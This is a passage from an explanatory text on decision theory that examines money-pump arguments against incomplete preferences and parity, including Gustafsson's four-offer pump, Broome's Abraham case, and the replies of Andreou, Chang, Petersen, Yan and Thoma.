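| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
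|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | coffee minus $1 | tea | either |
| Third | coffee | tea, or coffee minus $1 | accepts, out of caution |
| Second | tea minus $2 | coffee | either |
| First | tea minus $1 | tea minus $2, or coffee | accepts, out of caution |

At the fourth offer, she has a gap between the tea and the coffee minus a dollar, so she might choose either. At the third, she can have the coffee for free. If she refuses, she might later pay a dollar for the same coffee, and at best she will get the tea, which she does not prefer to the coffee. To be cautious, she must therefore take the coffee.

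She can foresee this when she considers the second offer. Refusing it will lead to the coffee, so she is choosing between the coffee and the tea minus two dollars. She has a gap between these and might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave her with the tea minus two dollars, which is worse than the tea minus one dollar, or with the coffee, which she does not prefer to the tea minus one dollar. Caution requires her to accept the first offer, so she pays a dollar to keep her own tea.

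At the first offer, she does not count the free tea among the possible results of refusing, even though she could still have it by refusing all four offers. She leaves it out because she expects to accept the coffee at the third offer, and she expects that only because she will then be worried about what she might do at the fourth. If she were sure that she would keep the tea at the fourth offer, she could refuse the third without risk. The free tea would then be a possible result of refusing the first offer, and the trader could no longer count on getting her dollar.

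Gustafsson adds that a trader could extend the series backwards, so that the drinker first chooses between paying a large sum to make the trader go away and facing a long run of such offers with gradually smaller payments. If her gap is robust enough, she pays the large sum.

### Which premises could a defender deny?

In plain words, the argument needs the following premises:

- If the drinker has a gap between tea and coffee, some small cost attached to either drink leaves the gap open.
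- It is irrational to pay for something that one could have had for free, if one knew all the offers in advance.
- If a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it is irrational, unless the person's beliefs or preferences already were.
- What is rational at a point of choice depends only on what is still available there. This is decision-tree separability.
- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person will in fact choose later.
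- The drinker works out her later choices first and reasons back from them. She trusts herself to be rational at any point that she can reach without an irrational choice.
- Somebody with these preferences could face these four offers.
- If certain preferences would force an otherwise rational person to pay in this way, those preferences are irrational.

The third and fifth premises are there only to support the principle of caution, and Gustafsson could assume that principle directly instead.

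A believer in parity can hardly deny the first premise, since the small-improvement argument relies on much the same idea. Gustafsson treats part of the premise as true by definition, because if any small cost could turn a gap into a preference, the gap would be no different in practice from indifference.

The third premise is more open to challenge. Rabinowicz imagines someone undecided between two complete rankings. One puts coffee above tea, and the other puts both tea and tea minus a dollar above coffee. The first ranking supports swapping the tea for the coffee, and the second supports paying a dollar to swap back. Both rankings put the tea above the tea minus a dollar, so both count against making the two swaps together. Neither swap is irrational alone, but the series is. Gustafsson objects that the person must be ignoring the second offer when she makes the first swap. Rabinowicz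 suggested to him that she might instead be wrongly confident that she will keep the coffee. Gustafsson's remaining objection is that a ban on the series alone is useless, because it never steers her away from completing the series. It is reasonable to demand that a rule for choosing do this, but a rule against making the second swap after the first would do it, and only the fourth premise excludes such a rule.

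*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, by Yan, argues against the second premise, or at least a close relative of it. Suppose the drinker could have had a better tea but took the coffee, and somebody now offers her the plain tea. If it is less rational to finish with something worse than one could have had, she should keep the coffee. Now suppose she could have had a better coffee but took the plain tea, and somebody offers her the ordinary coffee. By the same reasoning, she should keep the tea. In both cases, her last choice is between the same coffee and the same plain tea. If only the available options mattered, the comparison would have to favour the coffee in one case and the tea in the other, which is impossible.

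Blaming the first choice does not help. Yan compares a drinker who swaps with one who takes the same first drink and keeps it, so any difference between them must lie in the second choice. Caution does not help either, because a tempting offer follows whichever drink she takes first. Gustafsson discusses a pump with this structure and agrees that caution gives no protection against it, though he thinks a trader would gain little from it. Yan concludes that knowing a series of choices will end badly does not make it less rational, as long as each choice is acceptable on its own. This defends preference gaps, but it has the hard-to-accept implication that somebody who knowingly pays a dollar for her own tea has no reason to think she has done anything wrong.

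A defender who won't accept that consequence can keep the second premise and deny the fourth. Elliott Thornley emphasises in *there are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions, so their conclusions are not theorems, and thinks that an assumption crucial to the argument for completeness is probably false. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Thornley's point is that people with gaps in their preferences can avoid the pump by never accepting an offer they like less than one they have already turned down. Sami Petersen has since formalised this as a choice rule that makes incomplete preferences invulnerable to money pumps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also notes that many decision theorists never accepted completeness as a requirement. They ask only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without contradicting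 herself.

The rule changes the result at every stage of the four-offer pump. If the drinker reaches the fourth offer, she has already turned down the coffee, so she may not take the coffee minus a dollar, and she keeps the tea. She can therefore safely refuse the third offer, the coffee, though she may also accept it. At the second offer, she has already turned down the tea minus one dollar, so she may not take the tea minus two. Refusing the first offer now leads to either the tea or the coffee. The tea is better than the tea minus a dollar, and the coffee is not worse, so Gustafsson's own principle of caution requires her to refuse the first offer.

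This is essentially the answer Chang gave in 2005, extended to a longer series. It works only if turning something down can make an otherwise permissible later choice irrational, which decision-tree separability rules out.

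## Abraham at the mountain: whether earlier choices limit later ones

John Broome tells a version of the story of Abraham that has the structure of the two-step pump, but without a trader. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him there. Broome assumes that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better, but they are not equally good. Abraham may therefore set out. At the foot of the mountain, saving Isaac is still incommensurable with obeying God, so Abraham may also turn back. But the journey has badly damaged the trust between father and son, so turning back is worse than never having set out.

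Chrisoula Andreou analyses the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007). Staying at home corresponds to the fragrant tea, the sacrifice to the coffee, and turning back to the plain tea. She points out that the problem arises whether obeying God and saving Isaac are on a par or incomparable. It also arises if one is better but a reasonable person could not tell which. So someone who rejects parity still has to say what Abraham should do.

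Gustafsson considered the two-step pump a poor way to make money, but that doesn't help Abraham, because nobody is trying to profit from him. Abraham could avoid the worst outcome by being cautious. Under Gustafsson's principle, he must not set out, because he might turn back, which is worse than staying, and the journey cannot end in anything he prefers to staying. This holds even if he would in fact go through with the sacrifice. If the altar were in his own yard, he could permissibly obey God or refuse. Caution rules out obedience only because the journey gives him time to change his mind, which seems the wrong kind of reason for so grave a choice.

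### Changing one's mind

Broome has suggested that many such cases are not puzzling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports his view of a person who chooses a career in music over one in law and later takes a slightly worse legal job. She may simply have changed her mind, and Broome sees a puzzle only if she does not repudiate her earlier choice. Abraham might likewise decide at the foot of the mountain that he was wrong to set out. But by hypothesis setting out was permissible, and he has learned nothing new on the way. If he turns back while still thinking it was reasonable to set out, his choice remains puzzling.

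Nien-he Hsieh answers that what makes a career worth choosing also counts against switching. A career succeeds only if one stays with it, and a musician may come to care more about what music offers and less about what law offers. This is plausible for careers, but choosing a cup of coffee doesn't require perseverance, and Abraham changes course only once.

### Completing one's preferences

In *Incommensurable alternatives and rational choice* (2005), Andreou argues that a person's preferences can be complete even if some of her options are incommensurable, and that they should be complete over the options she faces, even the incommensurable ones. Complete preferences are compatible with incommensurable options if someone can prefer one option without judging it better, as Ben does with his pineapple juice.

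To see how much protection this gives, suppose each of the three juice drinkers has the apple-orange blend. On Monday a trader offers pineapple juice for it, and on Tuesday he offers plain apple juice for the pineapple. Every permissible ordering ranks the blend above plain apple, so anyone who makes both swaps ends up with a worse drink.

Ben makes the first swap because he ranks pineapple above the blend. He also ranks the blend above plain apple, so he ranks pineapple above plain apple and refuses the second swap. Any complete and transitive ordering gives the same protection, because someone who ranks the new drink at least as high as the old one must rank it above anything worse than the old one.

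Cleo makes both swaps, because on Tuesday she follows the apple ordering, which puts plain apple above pineapple. The trader could charge her for each swap, since she prefers the drink he offers each time. If she knew on Monday what she would want and could get on Tuesday, she would keep the blend, which she already ranks above plain apple.

Ann has a preference gap at each step, so she may make both swaps but does not have to. She could also follow Andreou's advice and still lose. Suppose she forms a preference for pineapple over the blend on Monday, and for plain apple over pineapple on Tuesday. She then has a preference about every pair she faced, but these preferences form a cycle with her standing preference for the blend over plain apple. To avoid this, she must fill each gap consistently with how she filled the earlier ones.

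Ben's protection is consistent with decision-tree separability, because on Tuesday he considers only the juices he can still have and how he now ranks them. But his ordering is one of several permissible ones, and nothing in Rabinowicz's model requires him to keep it. If he must keep it because he had it on Monday, his choice on Tuesday depends on the past, which violates separability.

### Judging the whole series

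In *Choosing Well* (2023), Andreou instead applies rationality to series of choices as well as to single ones. The book's main examples involve cyclic preferences. Warren Quinn imagined a "self-torturer" who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. Yet the highest settings are excruciating, and he would rather be at 0 than at 1,000.

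The self-torturer's preferences seem to give him no good place to stop. Andreou adds that people sort outcomes into categories such as "poor", "good" and "great". Thoma (2024) explains in *Preferences* that, on this view, a series of choices should not leave a person in a lower category than she could have reached, unless something unexpected happens. The self-torturer must therefore stop while his situation is still good, although he would prefer to go one setting further.

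Andreou also uses categories to understand parity, describing options that are on a par as "in the same league". According to a note in Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017), she reinterprets the small-improvement argument in these terms, so that the coffee and the tea belong to the same category of tastiness. This would explain why the more fragrant jasmine is still not better than the coffee, since a little more fragrance does not lift a tea into a higher league. Chang answers that the premises are only that neither drink is better, and that one has to assess them as they stand. Another difficulty is that the two jasmine teas are surely in the same league too, although one is better, so parity must involve more than being in the same league.

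For the same reason, categories may not help with Abraham. Turning back and never having set out could easily belong to the same category. But Andreou has another principle that does apply, which is that it is irrational to end up with an alternative that differs from another in only one respect, if that respect matters to the person and the alternative is less preferred in it. Turning back differs from staying at home only in the damaged trust, so the series of choices is irrational by this principle. Thoma points out that the principle is stated without reference to categories.

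Thoma's main criticism is that Andreou no longer needs categories for cyclic preferences once she judges whole series of choices. In Thoma's rule, one option "covers" another if the person prefers it to the other and to everything she likes less than the other. The academic who paid the dean $60 ended up with his original professorship, minus the money. The same professorship at no cost covers this outcome, because he prefers it to the costlier version and to every post he likes less than the costlier version. If it is irrational to make a series of choices that ends in a covered option, then his three swaps were irrational, and so is any series that leaves the self-torturer in agony, because a setting with little pain and a fair amount of money covers the highest settings.

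Thoma makes this case only for cyclic preferences, but the case for preference gaps seems to require even less. Abraham's preferences are not cyclic, and he prefers staying at home to turning back, so we can fault his series of choices using only a rule against ending up with something worse than one could have had.

Thoma does not conclude that preferences are the ultimate standard, because people form them by weighing particular features of their options and can make mistakes. Somebody who came to prefer paying a dollar for her tea to getting the same tea for free would still be losing a dollar for nothing. Thoma thinks this kind of consideration also counts against treating Andreou's overall categories as a standard.

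### Plans, commitments and forgone options

If turning back would complete an irrational series of choices, then Abraham must kill his son once he has set out. Few people will accept this, perhaps only because they don't believe Broome's assumption and think that saving Isaac is far better. If it is, Abraham should never have left home and should certainly turn back. It is easier to accept that a drinker must keep her coffee, but she still needs a reason to keep it.

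In his theory of planning, Michael Bratman holds that there is a general rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as there is no problem with it. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Andreou applies this to Abraham, who would adopt a plan and keep to it even though his preferences also allowed something else.

This demands less than some other forms of resolute choice. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay a person a million dollars if at midnight she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and she will have the money hours before she is due to drink it, so drinking it will then gain her nothing. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen think that she should still drink it if she did well to adopt the plan, a view many people find absurd. Abraham's plan only requires him to do something he does not disprefer. Bratman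 has more recently suggested that the pressure may be on a person's preferences to change to fit the plan. Abraham would then come to prefer going on to turning back, which would fill the gap as Andreou recommended in 2005.

Chang's later work relies on commitment. In *Hard Choices*, she says that when options are on a par, a person's reasons have in a sense "run out", and she concludes that there must be more to rational agency than recognising reasons and responding to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang holds that a person can then create a reason by an act of will. If the drinker commits herself to the coffee, she gains a new reason for it. Her earlier choice matters because she still has that reason when she is offered the plain tea, and it may be enough to make her refuse.

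Anders Herlitz objected in 2019 that views of this kind still allow money pumps. These views violate Basic Contraction Consistency, which says that if somebody may choose an option from a large set, she may still choose it after other options are removed. He thinks further formal conditions on how the will operates might solve the problem. A simpler worry is that if the drinker's will created her reason to keep the coffee, it might also be able to withdraw that reason when somebody offers her the tea.

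Sami Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, refers to forgone options directly. It has two steps:

1. The drinker sets aside every plan still open to her that leads to something worse, by her own preferences, than another open plan does. If she is indifferent between one of the remaining plans and one that she has set aside, she sets that aside too.
2. If several plans remain, she may not follow one that was already inferior at an earlier point, when she had more to choose from.

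The table applies the rule to the four-offer pump, in which the drinker starts with the tea.

| Offer | What she can still end up with | Left after step 1 | Left after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | tea, tea minus $1, tea minus $2, coffee, coffee minus $1 | tea, coffee | tea, coffee |
| Second | tea, tea minus $2, coffee, coffee minus $1 | tea, coffee | tea, coffee |
| Third | tea, coffee, coffee minus $1 | tea, coffee | tea, coffee |
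| Fourth | tea, coffee minus $1 | tea, coffee minus $1 | tea |

As under Thornley's simpler rule, she never pays, and her earlier choices matter only at the fourth offer. Petersen proves that an agent who follows the rule and knows the offers in advance never ends up with something worse than she could have had. This holds whether she picks a plan and reconsiders it at each step or reasons backwards from the last choice. The rule never requires her to choose against a preference.

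Petersen argues that a drinker who follows this rule differs from Ben in what she was free to do, even though an observer can predict that she will keep the tea once she has passed over the coffee. He compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can see where it will end up, but it could have gone either way. Before the first offer, the drinker could likewise aim for the tea or the coffee, and a slight improvement to one would not have obliged her to choose it. Ben would have had only one acceptable choice unless he ranked the two equally, in which case any improvement to one would have obliged him to choose it.

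These accounts disagree if the drinker's history changes. If she had planned to drink coffee but was never offered the fragrant tea, Bratman's pressure to keep to a plan applies, but Petersen's rule leaves her free to take the plain tea. If she instead passed over the fragrant tea on a whim, without any plan or commitment, Petersen's rule forbids her to take the plain tea, as Chang's 2005 answer did, but neither Bratman's theory nor Chang's later view gives her a reason to refuse it.

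### Is a forgone option a sunk cost?

Gustafsson objects that the fragrant tea is gone by the time of the second choice. Having passed it up is now a sunk cost, and only the drinker's preferences between the remaining drinks should guide her. He considers how she might argue for keeping the coffee. She could assume that her first choice was rational and reason that taking the plain tea now would mean it had been irrational, so she must not take the tea. Gustafsson replies that it is hard to see why the rationality of her first choice should matter to her now.

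*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* makes the same charge with the example of Hillary, who has paid for half a canal. If a half-finished canal that had formed naturally would not be worth completing, then hers is not worth completing either, however much she has spent on it.

However, if Hillary finishes a worthless canal because of the past, she takes the worse of her two remaining options. The drinker who keeps her coffee does not, and she avoids a loss by considering the past. Andersson and Herlitz suggest that incommensurability leaves room for further criteria, such as which option best fits a person's previous choices. Yan accepts that the drinker may use the forgone tea to decide, much as she might flip a coin, but denies that she must. If finishing the canal and abandoning it were equally good, Hillary could finish it because of the money she had already spent, but abandoning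 it would be just as reasonable.

This is a good reply to anybody who treats the past only as a tie-breaker. Andreou can say more, because she thinks people have large-scale concerns that last through a whole series of choices. The drinker wanted a good cup of tea or coffee, and she still wants one after her first choice. But keeping the coffee will not bring back the fragrant tea, and the plain tea is no worse than the coffee. Andreou still has to explain why a lasting concern should favour one of two drinks when neither serves it better than the other.

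### Three principles that cannot all be true

Yan shows what is at stake by setting out three plausible principles:

- If no risk is involved, it is less rational to make a series of choices that one knows will turn out worse than another available series than to make one that will not.
- If one series is more rational than another, some of the choices in them must differ in how rational they are.
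- If only the value of the options matters, it can be more rational to choose one than another only if the comparison between the options now available favours it.

The three principles conflict when two different histories lead to the same final choice between coffee and plain tea. The first two together make it more rational to keep the coffee after one history and the tea after the other, but the third doesn't allow this difference.

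Suppose someone gives up the second principle and says a series can be irrational even though every choice in it is fine. The drinker still has to decide whether to make the last swap. If there is no overall answer, rationality breaks up into countless separate verdicts, since every choice completes many series, including the one that contains all the choices of her life so far. If the overall answer always agrees with the verdict on the single choice, the verdict on the series makes no difference. If it sometimes agrees with the verdict on the series instead, the third principle is false too. Andreou therefore cannot simply add a standard for series to the usual standard for choices. To guide anyone, her standard must sometimes change what a person may do at the last step.

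Yan gives up the first principle, using an example of two parents who want the same things for their child. The first parent chooses between two very different drinks. The second then either keeps the chosen drink or exchanges it for a slightly worse version of the other one. If the second parent makes the exchange, the child gets a worse drink than one that was available. Yet neither parent could have got a drink they preferred by changing only their own choice. Yan concludes that neither parent was irrational, and that one person who makes both choices isn't irrational either.

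The example is less convincing if the parents can talk to each other first. They would surely agree not to make the exchange, and a single person can likewise plan not to make it. Yan rules this out by stipulating that the drinker's gaps stay as they are and that she cannot make commitments that change her preferences. The argument therefore applies to Petersen's rule, which leaves the gaps open, but not to someone who fills her gaps and keeps them filled, as Ben does, or who gives herself a new reason in Chang's way. Anyone who accepts Petersen's rule must reject the third principle and say that the drinker has to keep her coffee even though nothing about the two cups favours it.

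Gustafsson keeps both decision-tree separability and the ban on paying for what one could have had for free. He can do so because his version of the ban exempts people whose preferences are already irrational, and he thinks the preference gap is itself irrational. He also holds that whether someone is rational cannot depend on her situation, so a gap is irrational even if no trader ever appears. If he is right, an Abraham with no preference between obeying God and saving Isaac is irrational before he leaves home, and would have been even if God had never spoken to him.
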